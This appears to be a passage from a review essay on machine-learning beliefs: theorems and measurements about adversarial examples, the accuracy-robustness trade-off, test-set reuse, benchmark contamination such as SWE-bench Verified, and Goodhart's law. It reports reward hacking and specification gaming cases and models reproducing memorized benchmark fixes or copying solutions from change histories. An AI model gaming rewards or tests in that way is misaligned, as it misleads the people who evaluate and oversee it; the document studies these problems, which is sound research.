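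4. Cat images may crowd together in some places. Let *V* be their density where they are most crowded, divided by the density they would have if they were spread evenly. Then a region with a given share of the sphere holds at most *V* times that share of the cat images.

A random cat image is therefore either misclassified or open to attack with a probability of at least

1 − *V* · √(π/8) · exp(−(*n* − 1)ε²/2).

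For *n* = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is −15.4 and the exponential is about 2.1 in ten million. If cat images are spread evenly, *V* = 1, and multiplying by √(π/8), or 0.63, shows that at most 1.3 in ten million of them are safe. A step of 0.1 is small, since two random points on the sphere are about 1.57 apart. The proof does not depend on how the classifier works, so better training would not help.

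The bound falls below zero, and so guarantees nothing, once *V* exceeds about 7.4 million. In 3,072 dimensions, even a mild restriction on the images can make *V* that large. If all cat images have positive values in the same 23 coordinates, they occupy at most one part in 2²³ of the sphere, or one in 8.4 million. *V* is then at least 8.4 million, even if the other 3,049 coordinates can take any value.

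### From the sphere to photographs

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so real images lie in a cube rather than on a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar theorem for the cube, again with a bound that depends on how crowded each class is. The bound works well when the attacker is limited by the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. When the limit applies to each colour value, such as the usual 8 steps on CIFAR-10, the guarantees are much weaker than on the sphere.

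The theorems also use a broad definition of an adversarial example, under which an attack succeeds whenever the label changes, even if the altered image really does belong to the other class. If classes filled the sphere evenly, almost every image of a cat would be a small change away from an image of something else, so even a perfect labeller would count as vulnerable. People don't change their minds about what a photograph shows after a tiny alteration, which suggests that photographs are not spread out like this.

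Shafahi and colleagues listed ways around their theorem, including highly crowded classes and classifiers that may answer "don't know", and did not claim that adversarial examples are inevitable. They also tested whether high dimension alone makes images easy to attack. They took MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits measuring 28 × 28 pixels, and enlarged the images by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. They proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the distance needed to fool every classifier. The length of the image, measured the same way, also doubles, so the enlarged digits are no easier to attack in principle. An ordinary classifier was much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but adversarially trained ones followed the prediction, so the ordinary classifier's extra weakness came from its training.

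They then compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. Both collections have ten classes, yet the CIFAR-10 models were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They suggested that this is because neighbouring pixels in a digit are nearly always alike, so digits are concentrated in a small part of the cube, while photographs vary more. They concluded that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. They called the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes are measured. They also thought it impossible to know the exact distribution of real images.

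### Measuring concentration in real images

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found a way to test the theorem's assumption without the exact distribution, by estimating concentration from a sample of images. Every real classifier gets some images wrong, and these images make up its error region. Under their definition, an attacker succeeds by moving an image into the error region. The adversarial risk, which is the share of images on which an attacker can succeed, is therefore the share that lies inside the error region or within ε of it. If images were concentrated in the geometric sense, any error region holding 5% of them would lie close to nearly all the rest.

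They searched for an error region that grows as little as possible when extended. Their program found dense clusters of training images, drew boxes around them and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. On CIFAR-10 with the 8-step limit, a region containing 5.9% of the test images grew to 18.1%. The adversarially trained classifier of Madry and colleagues, the most robust at the time, had an adversarial risk of 53.0%. Because that classifier also made more ordinary errors, 12.7%, a larger region is a fairer comparison. A region with 14.2% of the images grew to 29.2%, almost 24 points below the classifier's adversarial risk, and concentration could not explain that gap.

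On MNIST the same comparison gave 8.3% for the region and 10.7% for the classifier, which Mahloujifar and colleagues took as a sign that the classifier was already close to the limit. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) undermined that conclusion with a better search in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. They replaced the boxes with a single flat cut through the space, treated everything on one side as errors, and chose the cut's direction so that few images lay just beyond it. They tested the method on artificial bell-curve data where the exact answer is known to be 84.13%, and it returned 84.18%. Every region the older method found on the same data covered all the points once extended.

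| Images | Attacker's limit per value | Smallest possible error region | Adversarial risk, 2019 estimate | Adversarial risk, 2021 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5% | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 5% | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |

Each figure is an upper bound, apart from sampling error, on the risk that concentration makes unavoidable, because the search found an actual region that grows that slowly. A better search can only lower the figure. The bound for CIFAR-10 is 6.3%, barely above the 5% error rate the researchers assumed at the start. Concentration therefore does not explain why the best CIFAR-10 models in 2026 still fail on about a quarter of attacked images.

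It may not be possible to train a model with an adversarial risk of 6.3%. The classifier behind that figure labels every image correctly outside the error region and incorrectly inside it. Building it would require already knowing the correct label of every possible image, which is what the classifier is supposed to work out. Prescott and colleagues write in a footnote that such a classifier "may or may not be learnable", and Mahloujifar and colleagues write that finding one may be infeasible.

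*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes the same point with a theorem called "No Free Robustness". Training may be unable to find a classifier that is both accurate and robust, even though human vision proves that such classifiers exist and deep learning routinely finds accurate ones. The paper shows why with the theorem, which describes a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a learning algorithm always finds a perfectly accurate one.

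### Data confined to small regions

In this literature, "concentration" has two nearly opposite meanings. Geometers call a space concentrated when almost every point lies close to any sizeable region. Other researchers call data concentrated when it is packed into regions with very little volume, a property that makes robust classification easier. "Localized" is a clearer word for the second meaning.

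*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized, meaning that nearly all of its images lie in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added. This is because almost all of a high-dimensional region's volume is near its surface. Shaving 0.001 off every face of a unit cube in 3,072 dimensions leaves only about 0.2% of its volume. Safe images have to lie in what remains after a layer of thickness ε is shaved off the region that the classifier assigns to their class.

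Localization alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could share the same small region. But if each class has its own region, and the regions are at least two of the attacker's steps apart, a robust classifier exists. It gives every point within one step of a region the label of that region.

Pal and colleagues also built an example on the sphere for which Shafahi's theorem guarantees nothing. The members of one class lie at distances from a fixed point that are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other class fills the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class grows without limit near the fixed point, so *V* is infinite and the theorem's bound is empty. Yet a hyperplane separates the two classes, and an attacker who can move an image by up to 0.01 can push only a tenth of the first class across it. Like the concentration measurements, these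 results show that a robust classifier exists but don't provide a way to learn one from data.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether real image classes are localized. The team turned the axes to follow the directions in which the images vary, then measured the volume of the smallest box they could draw around each class. In one collection, which contains photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, a typical class at 32 × 32 pixels fitted into a box with about 1/10^1,067 of the cube's volume, and at higher resolutions the boxes took up even less. The estimates are rough, since the team had to add tens of thousands of altered copies of the photographs to have enough data. But *V* would have to be vastly smaller for Shafahi's theorem to apply, and with these values its bound is below zero.

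The same team then found that attacks do get easier as images get larger. They trained 192 networks on three image collections, each at four resolutions, using four network designs and several defences. They measured the average squared change per pixel value needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of images. From 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, this fell by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures, where the network had to identify the generator. The result supports the belief that high dimension makes models vulnerable, although the theorem that seemed to explain it does not apply. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of neural networks.

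### Whether robustness costs accuracy

A related belief is that a model has to give up some ordinary accuracy to become robust. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) turned this belief into a theorem about an artificial problem with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the class 95% of the time, and many weak ones.

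Suppose there are 10,000 weak features. Each is an independent random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in class +1 or −0.03 in class −1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it falls on the correct side of zero 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can move that average from 0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that relies on it is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

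A cleverer classifier can't avoid this. Consider inputs whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features follow the pattern of class −1. Without an attacker, they occur only when the strong feature is wrong, so a very accurate classifier must output −1. But an attacker can change the weak features of class +1 inputs whose strong feature is right so that they look the same, and these inputs are 19 times as common. Each percentage point of accuracy gained by relying on the weak features therefore lowers robust accuracy by 19 points. A classifier with 96% accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% has at most 19%.

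Experiments also suggested a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when training data were scarce but reduced it when they used the full dataset. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models from the same period and found that smaller changes to an image could fool the more accurate ones. In its fitted curves, robustness falls by the same amount each time the error rate halves.

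Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that arguments for an inevitable trade-off rely on classes that lie very close together or overlap, and that the classes in standard image collections do neither. They found that any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 54 steps in some colour value, while the attacker may change each value by only 8. In SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the minimum difference is 24 steps once three faulty images are left out.

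They also proved that this kind of separation makes a perfectly accurate and robust classifier possible. Suppose possible images of different classes are always at least 16 steps apart, and a classifier gives each input the class of the nearest possible image. If an attacker changes a cat picture by less than 8 steps, every possible image of another class is still more than 8 steps away, so the original cat is closer and the label stays correct.

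This classifier needs a list of every possible image of every class, which nobody has. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances within a finite collection do not prove that whole classes are separate. Their measure also counts two photographs as far apart if they differ a lot in just one of 3,072 values, as two photographs of the same cat could easily do. The result refutes the idea that overlapping classes force a trade-off in these collections, but it does not make the classes easy to tell apart robustly.

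They blamed the training methods for the loss of accuracy in practice. Robust models did much better on their training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed that gap and improved both ordinary and robust accuracy.

The theorem and the reply are compatible. Tsipras and colleagues had already written that models might depend on brittle features even where a perfect, robust classifier exists. Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones of the same design, so the belief has held up as a description of the models people train. There is much less support for the claim that the nature of photographs makes this loss of accuracy unavoidable.

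### Rival explanations

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes a cause of adversarial examples other than concentration of measure. It argues that the weak features of the artificial problem have counterparts in real images, which it calls non-robust features. These are patterns that people don't notice and that help predict the correct label, but that a small change can reverse. Four of the five people who proved the trade-off theorem also worked on this paper.

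Their best-known experiment trains a network on labels that look wrong. They alter a picture of a dog slightly so that an existing model calls it a cat, then label it "cat", although a person still sees a dog. They do the same for a whole collection of pictures and train a new network on these alone. When they test the new network on unaltered pictures, it recognizes real cats as cats. Every visible object in the training set had the wrong label, so the network must have learned from the tiny alterations, and the patterns in them must also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

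This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another, because models trained on similar data learn the same useful patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues that we must conclude these patterns are more than quirks of one training set. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed how a computer had labelled adversarial images. They did well above chance on most of the images, so at least some of these patterns may be partly visible to people.

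Non-robust features explain what networks learn from the data, but not why networks represent those features in a way that makes them so easy to exploit. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that the cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Normally only a few features are active at once, so the interference is small, but an attacker can activate many at the same time. If a target feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each, and the attacker activates each of those by 0.1, each adds only 0.01 to the target, but together they add 1.

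Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 units. When they changed the data so that the networks used more superposition, the networks generally became easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability at one arrangement of features. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could not control superposition and could measure it only indirectly. Robust versions of the model showed less superposition by that measure, and a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features as normal in the last layer. The toy experiments are good evidence of a causal link between superposition and vulnerability, but how much of real models' vulnerability superposition explains is unknown. If it is the main cause, making a network robust would reduce the number of features it can store.

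Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined the size of the region that a network assigns to each class. They altered many samples of random noise until the network classified each one as, say, a cat with at least 90% confidence, then estimated how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10, or 20 by another method. A region that extends in nearly every direction fills so much of the space that any picture is close to it, so an attacker can reach it with a small change to the picture.

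Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust still had about 250. Some of the pictures made from noise looked like the right animal, but only in a few classes of the most robust networks. The comparison with people is somewhat lopsided because Salvatore and colleagues compare everything a network accepts as a cat with natural photographs of cats, whereas people also recognize cats in photographs with a little noise added in any direction. The evidence from the 18 networks is also a correlation, so adversarial training could reduce the number of dimensions and improve robustness separately.

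### Which results redirected research

None of these results changed how researchers build or test defences nearly as much as the attack papers did. Adversarial training and certified defences both predate Shafahi's theorem, and Gorton and Lewis still described adversarial training as the dominant defence in 2025. Researchers mostly carried on as before, and they were right to, since robust accuracy kept rising for years.

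The inevitability theorems redirected theorists. Justin Gilmer and colleagues had started the line of work earlier in 2018 with a proof for artificial data on two concentric spheres. Within about a year of Shafahi's proof, Mahloujifar and colleagues had a method for testing the assumption behind such results, and they concluded that the theorems "should not cause us to lose hope" of finding more robust classifiers. Prescott, Pal, Malekzadeh Goradel and their respective colleagues continued this work. Stating the belief as a theorem made this possible because the bound depends on *V*, which gave researchers a quantity to measure that the bare claim "attacks are inevitable" lacks. The measurements needed only public image collections and small teams, which is little effort compared with what would be lost by giving up on defences because of a theorem that doesn't apply.

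The effect of the trade-off theorem is harder to isolate. Researchers had reported the loss of accuracy by 2017, before anyone proved anything about it. In 2019 Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published TRADES, a widely used training method, in a paper with the trade-off in its title. But the earlier experiments could have led them to the method without the theorem. Zhang later joined Yang and colleagues in arguing that the trade-off is not inherent.

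Of this work, the relabelling experiment probably did the most to change how researchers look for a cause. It showed that a network can learn to recognize real cats from adversarial examples, which makes them hard to dismiss as random flaws, and any new explanation now has to account for that result. Gorton and Lewis list it among six phenomena that their theory should cover, and their paper's title is a reply to the title of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues. The superposition and misalignment accounts are too recent to have changed the direction of much research. Both predict that a real network would be harder to fool if it were trained directly for less superposition, or for class regions with fewer dimensions, but neither team has trained such a network.

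## The belief that test-set reuse inflates benchmark scores

For most of the 2010s, researchers tuned image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets and reported the results in thousands of papers. Many practitioners concluded that some of this progress wasn't real, because the models must have overfit those test images. Researchers tested this reasonable belief in 2018 and 2019 and found it mostly wrong. A related worry about language models later proved true, through a different mechanism.

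A test set consists of labelled examples that researchers keep out of training and use to estimate how accurate a model will be on new data. A model overfits when it does better on the examples that shaped it than on new ones. The examples that shape a model are usually training examples, but test examples can shape it too if researchers keep whichever version scores best on them. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this adaptive overfitting and warns that once information about a test set has reached the modeller, "it can never be a true test set again".

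Researchers do tune models on the test set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists examples from widely used code. For RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, researchers kept the version that scored best on one set of data and then reported its score on the same data.

### Why statistical theory made the belief plausible

If researchers finish a model before they look at the test set, its test accuracy will be close to its true accuracy. The typical error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), where *p* is the true accuracy and *N* is the number of test examples. With a true accuracy of 90% and 10,000 test examples, that is 0.3 percentage points. Testing many finished models at once makes it more likely that at least one gets a misleading score by chance, but *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains that this is little cause for concern with a test set of that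 size.

The guarantee no longer holds when researchers use the scores of earlier models to design later ones. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone fills in 1,000 answer sheets at random. Each sheet scores about 50%, and the luckiest scores about 51.6%. A person who sees all the scores can reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then take the majority answer to each question across all 1,000 sheets. The combined sheet will score about 60%, although this person would still get only 50% on new questions.

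Researchers don't build image classifiers this way, but they had spent almost ten years keeping what scored well and discarding the rest, which could plausibly have had a similar effect.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Ben Recht, who had asked for better experiments during the dispute over alchemy, helped to run the first direct test. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by repeating the steps that had produced the old ones. They had published a first version for CIFAR-10 alone in June 2018, as *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*

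For CIFAR-10 they drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection the originals came from, and two graduate students on the team followed the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet they collected 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded in about the same years as the originals. They showed crowd workers grids of 48 candidates and asked them to pick those belonging to a given class, as the ImageNet team had done.

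Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the drop equaled about five years of progress.

| Collection | Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
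| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

These drops could mean that test-set reuse inflated the old scores, or that the new images are harder than the old ones. Chance can't explain them, because with 10,000 images it moves a score by about one point at most. The pattern of drops across many models can show which explanation is right, whereas one model's drop is consistent with both.

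Suppose four models, from oldest to newest, score 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% on the old test set. In one scenario, half of the improvement over the first model came from overfitting. In the other, there was no overfitting, but the images in the new test set are harder and every model makes 50% more errors on them.

| Old test set | New test set, if half the progress was overfitting | New test set, if the images are harder |
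|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 70% |
| 85% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| 90% | 85% | 85% |
| 95% | 87.5% | 92.5% |

With overfitting, each extra point on the old test set adds only half a point on the new one, so a line through the results has a slope of 0.5. The newest model's score drops the most on the new set because that model has had the most tuning. The slope is 1.5 if the new images are harder, and the newest model's score then drops the least because it already makes the fewest errors.

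Accuracy on the new test images rose almost linearly with accuracy on the old ones, with a slope of 1.69 for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. Newer, more accurate models generally lost less accuracy on the new images than older models did, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If researchers had mostly been fitting their models to the old test images, both slopes should have been below 1.

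Recht and colleagues also showed how easily the choice of images can change a score. They built several ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs and removed incorrect images by hand. Models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test set when tested on the photographs that crowd workers had picked most often. They scored 11.8 points lower on the set used for the main results, which the team had built to match the original images in how often workers picked them.

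In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues pointed out a flaw in this matching. With only about ten workers per image, the measured rate is noisy. An image that 8 out of 10 workers picked might be picked by 70% of people, or by 90%. Raw Flickr results contain more poor candidates than ImageNet does, so a high measured rate was more likely to be an overestimate for a new image than for an ImageNet image. The new set was therefore harder than its measured rates suggested. They estimated that this bias explained most of the drop, leaving only about 3.6 points unexplained. Their correction further weakens the case for overfitting, because less of the drop is left to explain.

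### A cleaner test on Kaggle

The line did not rule out every kind of overfitting. As Recht and colleagues acknowledged, reuse might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would lower the line without flattening it. To check this, researchers need a second test set drawn at random from the same data as the first.

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, has many such pairs. It usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public scores during the competition. They see their private scores, which decide the winner, only at the end. If they overfit to the public part, their private scores should be lower than their public ones, and because the split is random, harder examples in the private part can't be the reason.

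In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, published later in 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions. They looked most closely at 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy. In 29 of these, the average gap was at most about 2 points, and the public score was lower about as often as it was higher. The other five had larger gaps but also obvious defects. One had a split that wasn't random, one used brain recordings from only seven people, and three had a public or private part with about 200 examples or fewer.

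They did find traces of overfitting. Among the top tenth of submissions to one large competition, public scores were about a point too high. They concluded that reuse had not changed which submissions ranked highest, and suggested 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, describes its authors as "deeply surprised" that reuse had turned out not to be a problem.

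### Why reuse did so little damage

Part of the explanation may be that researchers ignore most scores. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt had designed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which shows a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best. The person with 1,000 random answer sheets would learn almost nothing from it, because the trick depends on knowing all the unremarkable scores. Blum and Hardt noted that researchers may unintentionally filter scores in a similar way, since they rarely build on a model that fails to beat the record.

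Researchers also try only a narrow range of models. The networks that Recht and colleagues tested made many of the same errors on CIFAR-10, so choosing the best one could inflate its score only a little by chance. Their experiments could not show which explanation matters more. Having many classes may also help. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) notes that theory suggests this makes overfitting through reuse harder.

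In 2026, Fregonara and colleagues measured this effect by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks, choosing the settings either on separate data or on the test set itself. Choosing on the test set raised scores on every benchmark, but often by less than other sources of random variation, such as how the data was split. When they tuned every model on the test set, the ranking barely changed. These results support a much weaker form of the belief, that reuse inflates scores a little and rarely changes which model looks best as long as everyone does it. Comparing a model tuned on the test set with one that wasn't is still unfair.

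### Test problems in the training data

Image researchers trained models on a fixed collection of pictures that did not include the test set, so information about the test images could reach a model only through the scores. Companies train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which may already include test problems and their answers. This contamination can reveal far more than test-set reuse. A score on the 10,000 images of CIFAR-10 can take only 10,001 values, so a researcher would need at least 2,500 scores to work out every label. A model trained on a web page containing the answers can learn them all from that page.

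In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested for contamination in GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The team, at the data company Scale AI, named the ImageNet study as a major inspiration. For their new set, GSM1k, they had people write problems without help from any language model, discarded those that failed their checks, and kept 1,205 that matched GSM8k in the number of steps and the size of the answers.

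They also checked whether the new problems were harder, since that possibility had complicated the ImageNet results. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. Two language models that predate GSM8k scored about the same on both sets.

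Some newer models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model showed a drop, while the strongest models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or none. The image classifiers had kept their ranking, but two language models with similar GSM8k scores could perform quite differently on the new problems, so the old benchmark could mislead someone choosing between them.

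Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k problems also tended to show larger drops on new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the test. The relationship was moderate (*r*² = 0.36), so memorization was probably not the whole explanation. The affected models could also solve problems they had not memorized. For example, Phi-2, a small model, did 6 points worse on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

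The strongest models may have avoided a drop because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because they could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation, since Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company was unlikely to have filtered the data more carefully for that model alone.

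### OpenAI abandons SWE-bench Verified

Contamination caused more trouble in programming, where benchmark tasks often come from public code. In SWE-bench, a model has to change an open-source project's code to address a real bug report or feature request, and the result must pass the project's own tests. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that experts had checked, and AI companies soon routinely reported their scores on it in product launches. Brand and Denain, who reviewed the benchmark for the research group Epoch AI, called it one of the best public tests of coding agents but rated its contamination risk "High".

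In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is that many tests were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 often failed and found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%), or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. For example, some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%.

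The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question three other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. Google's model did so for one task when given only its identification number.

The faulty tests made contamination worse, because a model that had memorized the original fix could supply details it could not have worked out from the task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting with a particular name, and the model's written reasoning showed that its knowledge of the name came from the project's release notes.

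OpenAI's evidence proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points this added to their scores. Zhang and colleagues could estimate the effect for GSM8k because they had a matched set of new problems, which OpenAI lacked. The case for abandoning the benchmark is still strong, since the best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and faulty tests and memorized fixes could easily account for differences of a few points.

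OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, as a replacement. The non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) chose it for its public dashboard, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Scores on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of these tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

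### What each test changed

The 2019 results gave researchers no reason to stop reusing test sets, and they didn't stop. The results were valuable mainly for showing that a different problem deserved the effort. Both studies pointed to distribution shift, a difference between the data that researchers test on and the data a model meets later. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that resistance to artificial changes, such as added noise or adversarial examples, often did little to protect a model against natural differences between datasets. Three of the six researchers had also worked on the ImageNet study, so this is better evidence of a new direction for one team than for the whole field. The GSM1k study is stronger evidence of influence, because a separate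 team applied the method of rebuilding a test set to language models.

The work on contamination changed how people build tests. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private and promised to release it by June 2025. LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, records the date of each problem so that testers can use only those published after a model's training data ends. In its February 2026 post, OpenAI called for more benchmarks that experts write privately. GSM1k did not lead to all of these changes, since developers were already filtering benchmark problems out of training data before 2024.

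Outsiders can't check private tests, which is a serious drawback. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark and disclosed nothing about the benchmark's tasks. The same announcement included a SWE-Bench Pro score, with a note that AI companies had seen evidence of memorization. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an account of how people checked the benchmark, what they did to limit leaks, and how models do on any cleaner subset. This would help with internal benchmarks too, though readers would still have to trust the company's account.

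The 2019 results depended on the test sets being large and on no model having trained on them, conditions that nobody had needed to state at the time. SWE-bench Verified meets neither condition. It has 500 tasks instead of the 10,000 that Roelofs and colleagues suggested, and its solutions are on public websites from which many companies collect training data. Someone who knew only the 2019 results might have dismissed the worry about language models as the same false alarm.

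## Goodhart's law as theorems and curves for reward hacking

People who train models on a score often cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control, and later writers generalized this. In machine learning it became the folk belief that any proxy reward, optimized hard enough, stops tracking the true reward. Two groups formalized this belief within about a month of each other in autumn 2022, one as a theorem and the other as a curve fitted to experiments.

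### Anecdotes about gamed objectives

Before 2022, the belief spread mainly through stories. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes an evolutionary algorithm that was meant to design a circuit that kept time, but instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby PC. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described another well-known case in 2016, in which a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

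Victoria Krakovna merged several collections of such cases into one master list, which she announced in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that meets the literal objective without producing the intended result. A newer collection, *AI Finds A Way* (2026), separates cases where the reward is flawed from cases where the agent exploits a bug in its environment, which designers can fix without changing the reward.

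The stories show that reward hacking happens but not how often, because nobody collects examples of proxies that worked. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt to count cases, in which Alexander Pan and colleagues hand-built proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. They designed the proxies to study the problem, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often proxies in general lead to reward hacking.

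### A theorem about every possible proxy

Skalse and colleagues asked when optimizing a proxy reward could make behaviour worse. They describe behaviour as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if some policy has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than another policy. Otherwise, they are unhackable, and raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

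The theorem shows that if policies can mix actions with any probabilities, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable. One gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless because no change of policy can raise the score. The other ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, but finding such a proxy means specifying the designer's preferences completely.

Suppose a model chooses between three options, A, B and C.

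| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 1.5 | 1 |
| Always C | 2 | 2 |
| C 60% of the time, A 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The proxy ranks the three options correctly, but optimizing it can still lower the true reward. If training moves the model from the 60–40 mixture to always choosing B, the proxy reward rises from 1.2 to 1.5 while the true reward falls from 1.2 to 1.0. The same happens from any mixture of A and C in which C has a probability between 50% and 75%, because B is worth as much as a 50% chance of C by the true reward and a 75% chance by the proxy. The designer could remove the disagreement only by giving B a proxy reward of exactly 1, which would make the proxy identical to the true reward.

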